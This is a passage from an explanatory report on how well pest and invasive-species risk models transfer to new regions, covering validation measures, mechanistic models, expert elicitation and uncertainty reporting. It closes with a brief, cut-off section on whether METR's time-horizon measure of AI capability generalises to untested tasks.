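| 0.7 or more | 39 | 9 (23%) |
| Below 0.7 | 33 | 24 (73%) |
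| All | 72 | 33 (46%) |

Passing the test in another region halved a model's chance of failure, from 46% to 23%, so the test is useful but not conclusive. RWIP scores also assume that the local model is correct. If local records come mainly from roadsides, a transferred map gets a lower score for correctly showing that the plant could live away from roads.

This kind of test needs a species that has already invaded somewhere else. For cassava brown streak, the nearest equivalent compared the Ugandan model with reports from Zambia, the Congo and other countries, none of which had been used to fit the model.

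### No agreed measure of success

In 2018, Yates and colleagues asked 50 specialists which knowledge gaps most hindered the transfer of ecological models. The specialists gave the highest priority to how to assess transferability, and there was little agreement on which measures to use.

Studies still disagree about whether the Boyce index or AUC is better for judging transferred maps. *Species distribution model transferability and model grain size* used the Boyce index and mentioned some signs that it is more reliable for this purpose, but in Matsui's test it was less consistent than AUC.

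The way ecologists calculate the Boyce index explains part of this. They slide a window along the scale of suitability scores and, at each step, divide the share of records in the window by the share of map cells in it. The index is high if this ratio rises steadily with the suitability score. When a model moves to a new region, very few cells may get the top scores. In 26 of Matsui's 56 predictions, the highest window contained no records, and it never held more than ten cells.

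The index drops sharply when the highest window contains no records, even if the map is right. Suppose that window holds five cells, each with a 10% chance of containing a record, which is five times the regional average of 2%. There is still a 59% chance that none of them does. When Matsui left out the predictions with an empty top window, the correlation between paired Boyce scores rose from 0.43 to 0.66.

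Even ecologists who use the same measure may disagree about what counts as a good score. *Harnessing the power of machine and deep learning* (2026) calls a transfer accurate if its Boyce index is above 0.5. Matsui requires 0.7, and the 2026 study of invasive mussels requires 0.9.

Yates and colleagues suggest working out a *forecast horizon*, the point beyond which predictions are no longer good enough to use. It could be a distance, a number of years or a degree of difference in conditions. Finding it means choosing a measure of quality and a minimum acceptable value, and the people who will use the forecast can help to set both. Yates and colleagues doubt that one cut-off could suit every purpose. An official choosing where to send inspectors might accept a rough ranking of districts, while one deciding how many clean cuttings to grow would need a reasonably accurate date.

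## Which kinds of model and data transfer better?

Forecasters who have no second invaded region to test on must choose a model partly by asking which kinds have transferred well in other cases, and why.

### Predictions from growth and death rates

A species distribution model is built from mapped records of where a species has been found, while a *mechanistic model* is built from how temperature, moisture and food affect the organism's growth, survival and breeding, ideally as measured in a laboratory.

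CLIMEX, a commercial program that dates from 1985, sits between the two. The modeller enters a minimum, an optimum and a maximum for conditions such as temperature and soil moisture. The program uses these to score how well the species could grow in each week of the local year, and turns the weekly scores into an annual growth index from 0 to 100. It then reduces that index for cold, heat, drought and waterlogging. With only one kind of stress, the result is

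ecoclimatic index = growth index × (1 − stress/100)

A site with a growth index of 60 and a cold stress of 50 gets an ecoclimatic index of 30. If the cold stress reaches 100, the ecoclimatic index is zero, however high the growth index is.

The CLIMEX limits can come from experiments, but modellers can also adjust them until the map matches the recorded locations of the species. Faults in those records can affect a model fitted this way, just as they can affect any species distribution model.

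A *physiologically based demographic model* simulates a whole population from day to day. Ponti and Gutierrez (2023), in *Challenging the status quo in invasive species assessment using mechanistic physiologically based*, describe one for the tomato pinworm, a South American moth that attacks tomato plants. It works as follows:

1. Fit curves to laboratory results for how fast the insect develops at each temperature, how many eggs a female lays at each age, how temperature changes that number, and what share of insects die per day at each temperature.
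2. For one grid cell, read the day's weather, age the eggs, larvae, pupae and adults accordingly, remove the dead and add the new eggs.
3. Repeat this for every day and for each of about 33,000 cells, then map the number of pupae per square metre per year.

The pest persists if its summer growth makes up for its winter losses. Suppose a summer is long enough for three generations and each multiplies the population tenfold, so numbers grow 1,000-fold by autumn. If one insect in 500 survives the winter, the population doubles each year. If only one in 5,000 survives, it shrinks by 80% a year and dies out. A forecaster can do this calculation for a place with hot summers and icy winters even if nobody has recorded the pest in such a climate.

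Rates measured in experiments might hold under new conditions where correlations fail, because the experimenter changes one condition at a time. Field records could not separate the effect of altitude on cassava brown streak from the effect of scarce whiteflies, but an experimenter can keep the number of whiteflies constant and lower only the temperature.

Some relationships still change between regions. Cane toads tolerate cold to different degrees in different parts of their invaded range, so measurements on one population could mislead a forecaster about another. Most of these models also leave out natural enemies and competitors, so they show where a pest could live rather than where it will. The pinworm model includes no movement beyond a background level of immigration, so it cannot predict when the pinworm will arrive.

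Laboratory curves can be truncated too. The curve for the ambrosia beetle *Xyleborus bispinatus* was measured at only five temperatures, from 17 to 35 °C, so it gives no information about frost. Testing even five temperatures takes weeks per species, and experimenters can hardly run the same tests on a tree that needs decades to mature. By 2025 ecologists had published only about 50 mechanistic studies of where invasive species could live. More than half were on insects, and a quarter used CLIMEX.

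### The tomato pinworm

The moth reached Spain in 2006 and spread from there across Europe, Africa and Asia. Neither the European Union nor the United States had listed it as a quarantine pest. Ponti and Gutierrez compared the maps from three CLIMEX studies, led respectively by Desneux, Han and Santana, with their own model at 56 places where the moth was present in 2010.

| Map | Data behind it | Occupied places rated unsuitable, out of 56 |
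|---|---|---|
| CLIMEX, Desneux, 2010 | Thermal data only for temperatures above 12 °C | 16 |
| CLIMEX, Han, 2019 | Similar gaps | 15 |
| CLIMEX, Santana, 2019 | Records from the invaded range and a lower temperature threshold | 10 |
| Demographic model, 2021 | Experiments on cold survival, mostly from 2015 onwards | 2 |

The demographic model does clearly better on this count, but the count covers only places where the moth was present. A map that marked all of Europe as suitable would have missed none of the 56, so the comparison doesn't measure each model's false alarms. The records also don't show whether the moth survived the winter outdoors. If inspectors found it in a heated greenhouse, a map that rated the local climate as unsuitable may have been correct.

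Better data may explain more of the result than the better model does. Researchers did not publish measurements of survival below 12 °C until 2015, or below freezing until 2019, so a demographic model built in 2006 would have lacked them, as the first CLIMEX study did. The last CLIMEX map, which used a lower threshold and more records, missed fewer places than the earlier two. Running CLIMEX with the same cold-survival data as the demographic model would help separate the effect of the data from that of the model.

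Ponti and Gutierrez argue that if these measurements had existed before 2006, their model would have revealed the danger and led to quarantine measures. That is possible, but much of the research on cold survival came after the moth's invasion of central Europe had made the question obvious. The moth's probable origin in the cold Andean highlands was an earlier clue. The practical lesson is to measure a pest's survival at the temperatures of the country at risk before it spreads, whichever model will use the results.

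The team also mapped the risk in the United States and Mexico, which the moth had not invaded when they published. If it arrives, comparing its spread with those maps will provide a fairer test than Europe did.

### Tests between kinds of model

Tests of how well models transfer are scarce. Uribe-Rivera, Guillera-Arroita and colleagues reviewed models that simulate how species' ranges change and found no benchmark of how well they transfer (*The predictive performance of process-explicit range change models remains largely untested*). *Predicting species range dynamics* reports that, on a simulated plant community, models that included processes such as dispersal and population growth performed considerably better than purely correlative ones. But a simulated community is a favourable setting, because its creators know which processes matter.

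*Paleorecords Reveal Biological Mechanisms Crucial for Reliable Species Range Shift Projections* (Van der Meersch, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) used real trees and a much longer record. The team used nine models to simulate where beech, silver fir and three oaks had grown in Europe over the past 12,000 years, and checked the results against fossil pollen. Five were ordinary species distribution models. The other four were two versions each of PHENOFIT, which simulates the timing of leaves, flowers and fruit and the damage from frost and drought, and CASTANEA, which simulates a tree's use of carbon and water. One version of each took its parameter values mainly from measurements of the trees' biology. For the other, the team adjusted the values until the model matched where the trees grow today, as is done for a species distribution model.

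Every kind of model did worse in climates less like today's, but some declined faster than others. The last column of the table uses the team's slopes to show how a score of 0.60, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes when the difference in climate rises by 0.1 on the team's own 0-to-1 scale.

| Kind of model | Slope (95% interval) | A score of 0.60 falls to about |
|---|---|---|
| Species distribution models | −11.0 (−13.2 to −8.9) | 0.33 |
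| Mechanistic, fitted to records | −6.1 (−8.6 to −3.6) | 0.45 |
| Mechanistic, from measurements | −4.4 (−7.1 to −1.8) | 0.49 |

The models in the middle row were fitted to the same kind of records as the species distribution models, yet they kept more of their accuracy when transferred. Their equations allow only biologically plausible responses, which seems to help even when the parameter values are estimated from a distribution map.

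Over the past 8,200 years, when the climate was closer to today's, the species distribution models and the mechanistic models did not differ significantly in performance. The difference before then depended largely on where each model placed the trees at the start, about 12,000 years ago. When the team started the simulations 11,500 years ago or later, the models did about equally well. The advantage therefore comes mostly from one short period of very different climate, for which the team could not check the starting maps against pollen. Few pests are as well studied as European forest trees, and a test through time on one continent does not include the new enemies and hosts a species would meet on another.

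The people who compare methods often built or favour one of them. Ponti and Gutierrez developed the pinworm model that beat CLIMEX, and Isabelle Chuine, who co-wrote the tree study, developed PHENOFIT. Developers know how to get the best from their own model and may put less effort into the others, though that doesn't make their results wrong. A comparison is more convincing when each team runs its own model and submits its predictions before seeing the test data.

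### The myrtle rust dispute

Experts also disagree about how to use a chosen method. Myrtle rust is a fungal disease of guavas, eucalypts and their relatives that appeared in Australia in 2010. Some specialists regarded the Australian fungus as a separate species, *Uredo rangelii*, because its spores have a patch without spines. Others considered it a minor variant of the guava rust known from South America.

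Elith and colleagues (2013) tested how much the rust's classification affects risk maps. They fitted MaxEnt to different sets of records, including 94 for the whole guava rust group and 27 for *Uredo rangelii* alone. The map for the whole group showed the highest risk along the east coast, from northern Queensland to southern New South Wales. The *Uredo* map put less emphasis on northern Queensland and more on the cooler inland south-east. They took no side on the classification, but concluded that doubt about it should count alongside other sources of uncertainty, because inspectors would go to different places depending on which map they used.

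Kriticos, Morin and Webber (2014), in *Taxonomic uncertainty in pest risks or modelling artefacts*, replied that the difference came mainly from the modelling. They raised five main objections:

- *Extrapolation.* Beyond the most extreme value in the fitting data, the models kept suitability at its last value. The *Uredo* map consequently marked deserts and alpine areas as suitable.
- *One bad record.* A point in north-western Argentina seems to be the centre of Tucumán, a province at the foot of the Andes with a wide range of altitudes. The real specimen probably came from somewhere warmer and wetter. One record in 27 can shift a fitted curve a long way.
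- *Changing comparison areas.* The team used different background areas for *Uredo* and for the wider group, so the maps could differ even if the classification made no difference.
- *Unstable predictors.* The models disagreed about which climate variables mattered most. Agreement between their rankings was 0.21, where 1 would be perfect.
- *Nested ranges.* The *Uredo* records are a subset of the 94, so the whole group must be able to live anywhere that *Uredo* can. A map that gives the smaller group more territory has to be wrong.

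The last objection is right about biology, but the maps could come out that way without any fault in the software. Suppose a variant has 20 records, 10 of them from cool places, and the whole group has 100 records, with only those same 10 from cool places. A model that scores places relative to one another will rate cool places highly for the variant and poorly for the group, although the fungus grows there equally well. Kriticos and colleagues themselves warn that suitability scores from different MaxEnt maps are not comparable. An official who read the group's lower score as lower risk would still be mistaken.

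They also criticised how Elith and colleagues had checked for extrapolation. The check, which used MESS, compared conditions in Australia with those across the whole background area instead of those where people had found the fungus. The background covers a wider range of conditions, so less of Australia looked unfamiliar.

Kriticos and colleagues argued mostly from the published maps and curves. Refitting the models without the Tucumán record, and with the same background for all of them, would show how much of the difference remains. Elith and colleagues seem not to have published a reply. The critics again had a stake, because Kriticos and Morin had published their own CLIMEX map of the rust in 2013. But their advice that officials plan for the whole group does not depend on who is right about the maps, because the two forms are hard to tell apart in the field and would call for the same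 response.

### Fewer predictors and averaged models

In a 2020 synthesis, Liu and colleagues found that models with more predictors transferred worse. One reason is that each added predictor is another variable that could fall outside its source range. If every predictor had an independent 5% chance of doing so at a target site, a model with 4 predictors would have to extrapolate at 19% of sites and a model with 19 at 62%. Climate variables are correlated, so the real gap would be smaller.

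Removing a predictor helps only if the pest doesn't depend on it. A cassava model without whitefly numbers would be simpler but would probably transfer worse. The number of parameters isn't a good guide by itself either. PHENOFIT has about 30 and CASTANEA about 80, but biological knowledge limits the values those parameters can reasonably take, whereas a flexible statistical curve can fit any chance pattern in the records.

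The same synthesis found no benefit from ensembles, perhaps because their members shared the same faults. Van der Meersch and colleagues warn against judging uncertainty from very similar models, especially in unfamiliar climates. Comparing a mechanistic model with a statistical one is more useful, because they are less likely to fail for the same reason. If the mechanistic model rates a district as suitable and the statistical model does not, the forecaster can ask whether the pest cannot live there or has never reached it.

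### Records from the invaded region

Once a pest has arrived, local records can soon be more useful than any number of records from abroad. In *How to model a new invader*, Young, Williams and colleagues (2025) retraced the invasions of 13 plants in North America. At each stage, they fitted models to the North American records known by then, to records from the plants' global range, or to both, and checked which models best predicted where the plants would end up.

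At the earliest stage, the combined models did best on average and varied least between species. Once as few as 100 American records were available, models fitted only to those records did better than both the global and the combined models, partly because the United States has better maps of site conditions than the world as a whole. The earlier tests on the Asian hornet in France fit this pattern, because adding Asian records to the European ones made the long-range predictions worse.

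The figure of 100 records is an average over 13 plants in one very large country, so forecasters should not treat it as a general threshold. The first 100 records of another pest might all come from around one port and cover a narrow range of climates. Testing on later records from the same country may also have favored the local models, because American botanists probably kept searching the same kinds of places.

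A region with no records still depends on data from elsewhere, but the result suggests how it could plan for an arrival. Nigeria inspects about 600 cassava fields each year. If 5% of them had the disease, inspectors would need more than three years to collect 100 records. Extra surveys straight after the first detection could make a local map the better choice sooner.

### Partial pooling

Forecasters need not switch abruptly from foreign data to local data. *Partial pooling* lets a parameter such as the transmission rate differ between regions, but treats the regional values as draws from a common distribution:

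log β*ⱼ* ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

Here β*ⱼ* is the rate in region *j*, μ is the average of the logarithms over all regions, and τ measures how much regions differ. Suppose local data give an estimate of log β*ⱼ* with standard error *s*. If μ and τ are known, the best estimate for that region is a weighted average of the local value and μ, and the local value has the weight

*w* = τ² / (τ² + *s*²)

For example, suppose the typical rate elsewhere is 0.30 a day and an early local estimate is 0.60. With no local data, the forecaster would use 0.30. If *s* equals τ, the two sources get equal weight and the combined estimate is 0.42. Once more surveys have reduced *s* to a third of τ, the local value gets 90% of the weight and the combined estimate is 0.56.

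The method also widens intervals that leave out differences between regions, such as the one for the transmission rate of citrus greening in Texas (0.33 a day, interval 0.27 to 0.41). If one standard deviation between regions were a factor of 1.5 (an invented figure), the 95% range for California would run from about 0.11 to 1.0 a day. This range includes the variance between regions twice, once for each state, because either state may be atypical.

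The weakness is that τ is hard to estimate, because one source region gives no information about it and two or three give very little. By chance, two regions will differ by less than a quarter of τ about one time in seven, and a forecaster who saw such a pair would think the rate hardly varies. The table shows what a careful forecaster would have to report if the source regions appeared to vary by a factor of 1.5 and their rates were known exactly.

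| Source regions | True τ could plausibly be, compared with the estimate | 95% range for a new region: average rate divided or multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 to 32 times | 550 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 times | 7.5 |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 times | 3.4 |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 times | 2.6 |
| 20 | 0.8 to 1.5 times | 2.4 |

With two regions, the range is too wide to be useful. The forecaster can narrow it by using outside knowledge, such as how much transmission rates differ between regions for similar diseases. Using districts within one country as the "regions" gives more data points, but districts may differ less than countries do. Even so, citrus canker spread at rates that differed threefold between two sites in Dade County, which suggests that τ can be large over short distances.

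Partial pooling also assumes that the new region resembles a random draw from the same population as the old ones. Regions with an outbreak to measure are mostly places where the disease spread well, so the average rate may be too high for a region it has not reached. If the regions differ in something measurable, such as temperature, the forecaster can let the average depend on it, and τ then covers only the remaining differences. Three regions are too few to estimate that dependence reliably, but a laboratory experiment on how temperature affects the insect could provide an estimate.

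## How should the uncertainty be reported to those who must decide?

A forecaster who has pooled outbreaks from three regions may conclude that a disease could spread 7.5 times faster or slower than average in a fourth. A risk map gives each district one colour, so it doesn't show that range. Two orange districts look equally threatened, even if surveyors have studied one for years and nobody has collected any records in the other.

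The International Pest Risk Mapping Workgroup, made up of ecologists, economists, modellers and risk analysts, recommended ten improvements to pest risk mapping in the 2010 paper by Venette and colleagues. These included better ways to represent uncertainty and more contact with decision-makers about how to read and use the maps. NC State, where two of the researchers worked, described a "big disconnect" between the scientists who make the maps and the people who use them in its press release (2010).

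The group's methods have improved faster than its communication. In *Invasive alien species in the food chain*, Kriticos, Venette and colleagues (2013) reported that by the group's 2012 meeting in Norway, members had developed new ways to handle uncertain parameters, and the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization had adopted a risk assessment framework from an affiliated project. But Kriticos and colleagues conceded that risk communication clearly needed more work. Yemshanov, Koch and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying uncertainty in pest risk maps and assessments*, observed that maps of new invasions rarely showed uncertainty. At best, readers got a separate uncertainty map or a few coarse classes that combined risk with uncertainty.

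### What each format conveys

| Format | What it tells the reader | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Paired maps of risk and confidence | Where the estimate is weak | How to weigh one map against the other |
| Mask over unfamiliar areas | Where the model has little relevant data | The risk under the mask |
| Scenario set | How much the forecast depends on an assumption | How likely each scenario is |
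| Arrival-time range | How long there is to prepare | The chance that the pest does not arrive in the period |
| Probability from expert judgement | A number to compare with costs | The reasons and disagreements behind it |

Davis, Groom and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducible WiSDM*, used the first two formats for the North American blueberry, a garden shrub that has begun to escape from nurseries in Belgium. Their software produces one map of the invasion risk in each square kilometre and another of the model's confidence. It can also blank out predictions whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold, which they set at 0.7.

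The risk maps for 2040–2070 show northern Belgium becoming much less suitable for the blueberry. An official who saw only those maps might stop worrying about the plant. But most of the future predictions score below 0.4 on the confidence maps, and the mask removes nearly all of them. Even under the present climate, confidence was low where the model predicted the plant would be absent. Davis and colleagues therefore suggest that surveyors also consider those places, especially in protected areas or along likely routes of spread.

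Readers could easily mistake a blank area on a map for a safe one, so areas where predictions are hidden need their own colour and a label such as "not enough data to say". The forecaster also has to choose a cutoff for hiding predictions, based either on confidence or on how unfamiliar the conditions are. With a confidence cutoff of 0.7, for example, the map would show a prediction at 0.71 and hide one at 0.69, even though the second is hardly worse.

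Scenarios work best when they represent choices the official controls, such as whether to keep spraying. When they represent different guesses about nature, like the three curves for flavescence dorée, readers may assume the middle one is the most likely or that the truth must lie between the outer two. The forecaster should say whether there is any reason to believe either assumption.

Reported arrival times should account for the simulations in which the disease never arrives. In most of the cassava simulations, Nigeria is still free of the disease in 2050, but an average arrival date calculated only from the other runs would fall before then. Stating the chance of arrival by each date, calculated from all the runs, avoids this problem.

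### The European procedure for expert judgement

Sometimes no model includes everything that matters, and someone has to judge the rest. EFSA's 2018 guidance sets out a procedure for this. In outline, it works like this:

1. The assessors phrase each question so that it has one answer that somebody could in principle measure, with a unit, a place, a date and a stated set of control measures.
2. They gather the evidence and list what is uncertain about it.
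3. Experts give values for several *quantiles*, typically the 1st, 25th, 50th, 75th and 99th percentiles. They consider the extremes before the middle, so that they do not settle on a favourite value and stay too close to it.
4. The assessors fit a probability distribution to these values, and the experts check that it represents what they believe.
5. A computer combines the distributions by random draws, as in the grape-loss forecast.
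6. The assessors list the uncertainties that the model still leaves out and judge how much these could change the result.

Suppose the experts' five values for the number of infested districts in 2035 are 5, 18, 30, 45 and 100. An official can see from these values, but not from a word like "moderate", that the experts think the true number is as likely to be between 18 and 45 as outside that range, and that they see a 1% chance of more than 100.

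The last step, in which experts adjust for what the calculation omits, matters most when a model is applied to a new region. If the calculation gives a 95% range of 10 to 60 districts but ignores a possible trade in infected plants, the experts can widen the range, or keep it and say they are only 80% sure it contains the true number. Either is more useful than a precise range followed by a paragraph of warnings, which leaves the official to guess how much the warnings matter.

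Experts' quantiles can also be checked against what later happens. Over many assessments, about half of the true values should fall between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If only a quarter do, the experts have been too confident, and later panels can allow for that. For a pest that has not arrived, though, the check may take decades, and experts who judge well for familiar regions may not do so for new ones.

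### What a conformal guarantee covers

The confidence maps for the blueberry come from *conformal prediction*, a method of judging each new prediction by comparing it with cases whose answers are known. In one common version, the forecaster sets aside, say, 99 sites where the plant lives and 99 comparison sites where it presumably does not. Suppose the model then gives a new site a suitability score of 0.8.

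- *If the plant is present:* 49 of the 99 occupied sites scored 0.8 or less. Counting the new site as well, its p-value for "present" is 50/100 = 0.50, so its score is quite ordinary for an occupied site.
- *If the plant is absent:* 4 of the 99 comparison sites scored 0.8 or more. The p-value for "absent" is 5/100 = 0.05, so its score would be unusual for an unoccupied site.

The forecaster then chooses an error rate (20% by default in the software) and keeps every answer whose p-value is above it. Here only "present" remains. Davis and colleagues define confidence as 1 minus the second-highest p-value, which gives 0.95 here.

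The guarantee comes from ranking the sites' scores. If the plant lives at the new site, and that site is *exchangeable* with the 99 occupied ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The method wrongly drops "present" only if the new site's score is among the 20 lowest, which happens 20% of the time. This holds without any assumption about the shape of any curve, and even for a bad model, although with a bad model the method will often keep both "present" and "absent".

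Exchangeable means that the order of the sites carries no information, so any of the 100 could equally well have been the new one. Moving to a new region breaks this assumption. Suppose the plant tolerates heat that did not occur in the source region, so the model gives low scores to many of the places it occupies in the target region. If 60% of the places it occupies there score below the cut-off, the method will wrongly rule out the plant at 60% of them, although the error rate stated on the map is still 20%.

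Davis and colleagues recommend the method over maps that show only how unfamiliar the climate is. The "guaranteed error rate" they attribute to it doesn't strictly apply to their maps of the future climate. It is doubtful even for the present climate, because they placed the comparison points only where the climate scored below 0.5 in a worldwide model. Such places are probably easier to rule out than a typical Belgian site where the blueberry is absent.

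They also tested the model on 111 Belgian records from 2011 to 2021 that they had not used to fit it, and it classified 90% of them correctly. That is encouraging for the present climate, but the test could not reveal false alarms, because all 111 records came from places where the plant lives and the model marks much of northern Belgium as suitable.

Statisticians can restore the guarantee under a pure covariate shift by giving more weight to the known sites whose conditions are most common in the target region. This works only if some known sites have those conditions, and it can't correct a relationship shift.

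High confidence can also mean that a site resembles neither group. If both p-values are 0.01, the confidence is 0.99, even though the model's data include no occupied or unoccupied site with a similar score. The forecaster can catch such cases by also mapping the higher of the two p-values.

### Which plants make the list

Officials often need a list of species to ban rather than a map. Holle, Rönnfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in blacklisting potential Pacific plant invaders using species distribution models*, examined how much such a list depends on the modeller's choices. They took 82 plants that are invasive in Hawaii and estimated where else in the Pacific each could live, using 25 island groups for the main comparison. They varied four things:

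- *Algorithm*: two kinds of regression and two methods based on decision trees.
- *Plant records*: from the native range only, or from the whole world.
- *Site conditions*: climate alone, or climate and soil.
- *Threshold*: three rules for the score above which a place counts as suitable.

They then ranked the plants in three ways, two of which appear below. One ranking uses the share of the islands' total area that is suitable, and the other uses the number of island groups with any suitable habitat. The percentages show how often a plant moved between groups of ten, for example from the top ten to the second ten.

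| What changed | Ranked by area: mean change in rank | Ranked by area: moved group | Ranked by island groups: mean change in rank | Ranked by island groups: moved group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 14.1 | 76% | 4.0 | 24% |
| Plant records | 13.5 | 71% | 3.3 | 20% |
| Site conditions | 11.7 | 67% | 2.9 | 17% |
| Threshold | 7.8 | 59% | 2.3 | 14% |

For comparison, randomly shuffling the list of 82 plants would move them about 27 ranks on average, and 88% would change group. Changing the algorithm moved plants about half as far. The percentages exaggerate the instability, because even a slip from 10th to 11th counts as a change of group. The ranking by island groups probably looks stable partly because plants with the same number of suitable island groups share a rank.

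The threshold had the smallest effect on the rankings but the largest on the risk scores behind them. For the score based on total area, it accounted for 71% of the variation that the analysis attributed to the four choices. A lower threshold makes more land count as suitable for nearly every plant, so the scores rise while the order changes less. The threshold therefore matters less to an official who will ban the ten highest-ranked plants than to one who will ban every plant that could live on more than half of the land.

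Some plants' rankings changed greatly with the choice of data. Japanese barnyard millet, a chilli pepper (*Capsicum frutescens*) and the hyacinth bean each ranked in the top 10 on at least one list when the models used worldwide records, but fell out of the top 30 when the models used only records from the plants' native ranges. The weed *Erigeron bonariensis* fell just as far when the team left out soil. Models fitted only to native records also predicted suitable habitat on fewer of the island groups that a plant had not reached, an average of 66% compared with 74% for models fitted to worldwide records.

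Holle and colleagues nonetheless describe most of the rankings as robust. That description fits their final lists, which average the four algorithms and group the 52 plants ranked below the top 30 into a single class. A core of plants stayed in the top 30 whichever records and site conditions the team used.

The four choices give 48 versions of each ranking (4 × 2 × 2 × 3), so the report could list how many versions place each plant in the top 10, such as 46 for one plant and 11 for another. These counts are not probabilities, because all 48 versions could share a fault, but officials would see which entries depend on a modeller's choice.

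Even a stable rank is not enough to decide what to do. Guava ranks high on all three kinds of list, but it already grows on 22 Pacific island groups, so a ban may come too late. Rose myrtle grows on only two, and the models predict suitable habitat for it on all 25 groups.

### When does a wider range change the decision?

Suppose a yearly survey of a district costs $20,000. If a pest has established there, finding it early saves $1 million. The survey pays for itself if the chance of establishment exceeds 2%, because 2% of $1 million is $20,000.

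Forecasters give one district a 4% to 6% chance of an outbreak and another a 0% to 30% chance, and both estimates average 5%. In either district, a survey costs $20,000 and saves $50,000 on average, so the official should survey both. The second district's much wider range doesn't change that decision.

The range does matter if the official could learn more before deciding. In the first district, every value in the range is above 2%, so further study of the chance could not change the decision. For the second district, suppose the range reflects only uncertainty about whether the pest can survive the winter. There is a five-in-six chance that it cannot, which would make the chance of establishment 0%, and a one-in-six chance that it can, which would make the chance of establishment 30%.

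| Second district | Average net gain |
|---|---|
| Survey without further study | 5% × $1,000,000 − $20,000 = $30,000 |
| Find out first, then survey only if the pest can survive the winter | 1/6 × (30% × $1,000,000 − $20,000) ≈ $46,700 |

A laboratory test that settled the question would therefore be worth up to about $16,700, if the result came back in time. A test that was sometimes wrong would be worth less. If the same question affected 20 districts, one test would serve them all and could be worth 20 times as much.

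An official needs three numbers for each district: the average chance, the range, and the chance at which the decision changes. A forecaster who knows the third number can mark the districts where the range crosses it. Better data could be worth the cost in those districts, which are often not the ones with the widest ranges. For example, a range of 10% to 60% is wide, but every value in it justifies a $20,000 survey, so narrowing the range would not change the decision.

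In *Robustness of risk maps and survey networks to knowledge gaps*, Yemshanov, Koch and colleagues (2010) applied a related idea to the *Sirex* woodwasp. They asked how wrong a model's assumptions could be before its map stopped being useful, and mapped the places where uncertainty might change what managers do. They then used the result to choose the survey network most robust to gaps in knowledge.

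### Ranking places for cautious managers

Yemshanov and colleagues object to separate uncertainty maps because officials must then combine risk and uncertainty themselves, which may lead to biased decisions or inaction. They prefer to include the uncertainty in the ranking. An earlier paper, *A dominance-based approach to map risks of ecological invasions* (2012), combined the likelihood of establishment and its uncertainty in one map of eastern and central Canada.

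Their 2013 study concerned insects that travel in campers' firewood, which is one way the emerald ash borer has spread across North America. The team had no good data on firewood, so they used reservations at more than 1,700 federal campgrounds in the United States as a substitute. They divided the continent into cells of 15 by 15 km and simulated campers' journeys from each. This gave every cell a distribution of probabilities of sending a pest to a particular state. They ranked the cells using two rules:

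- *First-degree stochastic dominance*: one place ranks above another if it is at least as likely to exceed every possible level of risk, and more likely to exceed at least one.
- *Second-degree stochastic dominance*: this compares the running totals of the two cumulative distributions. If two places have the same average, the one with the less variable estimate ranks higher.

The first rule can't rank the two districts in the survey example, because the district at 4–6% is more likely to have a risk above 3%, while the one at 0–30% is more likely to have a risk above 10%. The second rule ranks the district at 4–6% first because the two districts have the same average and its range is narrower.

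On the firewood maps, the two rules gave similar results for the places with the highest and lowest risk. Of the area in the top class under the first rule, 97% stayed there under the second. The second rule generally gave lower ranks in the middle, where almost 90% of the area ranked between 0.25 and 0.5 fell to between 0.05 and 0.25. But the ranks show only relative order, so if nearly every place in the middle falls, their order may hardly change. When the team averaged the ranks by destination, Texas stayed first and California moved from fourth to second.

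The usual objection to the cautious ranking is that it favours well-studied places. The two rules differed most in rural areas and on the edges of cities, where the team had fewer travel records. Inspectors who follow the cautious ranking will tend to work where data are already plentiful and collect still more there. Estimates for the neglected places will then stay uncertain, which will keep those places low on the list.

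The rule also treats the chance that a pest arrives as a gain, because it comes from finance, where a cautious investor prefers a certain return to an uncertain one with the same average. This makes sense for a manager who wants to be sure that inspections find something, but a manager who fears a disaster should worry more about the uncertain places, at least if their errors are linked. If a hundred districts each had an independent 5% chance of infestation, about five would be infested. But if the outcome in all of them depended on the same unanswered question about winter survival, there would probably be no infestations, with a one-in-six chance of about 30.

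The same researchers have also treated uncertainty in the opposite way. In *Making Invasion models useful for decision makers*, Yemshanov, Koch and Ducey (2015) ranked Canadian municipalities by the risk of receiving forest insects with truck freight. They used a technique for choosing investments, which gave the highest ranks to places with a high likelihood of invasion, high uncertainty, or both. Yemshanov, Koch and colleagues (2013) had already compared the two approaches and said the choice between them depends on the decision-maker's preferences.

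That choice should depend more on the consequences of a mistaken action than on the manager's temperament. Yemshanov and colleagues justify the cautious ranking by citing actions that are irreversible, expensive or unpopular. A manager who is considering felling every ash tree in a town has good reason to start where the evidence is strongest. Inspections are cheap and produce information, so it makes sense to send some inspectors to uncertain places. An agency that uses the cautious ranking for surveys could reserve part of its budget for districts where a result might change its plans.

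### Do readers understand the maps?

Advice about reporting formats rests mostly on argument. Davis and colleagues call their confidence maps intuitive, and Yemshanov and colleagues believe that including risk aversion makes maps more credible, but the firewood study did not test its maps with any managers. Few published experiments seem to compare how officials read different versions of the same pest map.

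Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could take one forecast and give some plant-health officials a plain risk map, others a pair of maps, and others a masked map. They could ask each official to place 20 traps, then run simulated invasions and count how many each group's traps would have caught early. They should also ask the officials what the blank areas on the masked map mean, since anyone who answers "no risk" will send no traps there.

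## Do measurements of AI capability carry over to work the systems were not tested on?

A company deciding whether an AI system can take over some of its work has a problem like the Nigerian official's, because it must use results from one set of tasks to predict how the system will do on different ones. The test suite corresponds to the source region, and the company's work corresponds to the target region. There is a covariate shift if the company's tasks are longer than those in the suite, and a relationship shift if the system fails more often on the company's tasks than on test tasks of the same length.

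Much of the argument is about the *50% time horizon*. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced this measurement in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. For OpenAI's model o3 it was about 110 minutes, and the figure for the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

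### How METR measures a time horizon

The current procedure, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it, goes roughly like this:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task. It takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on experts' estimates instead.
2. An AI *agent*, meaning a model with software that lets it run programs and work through many steps, attempts each task six times. In most cases a computer checks the result.
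3. METR fits a logistic curve linking the agent's chance of success to the time people needed.
4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

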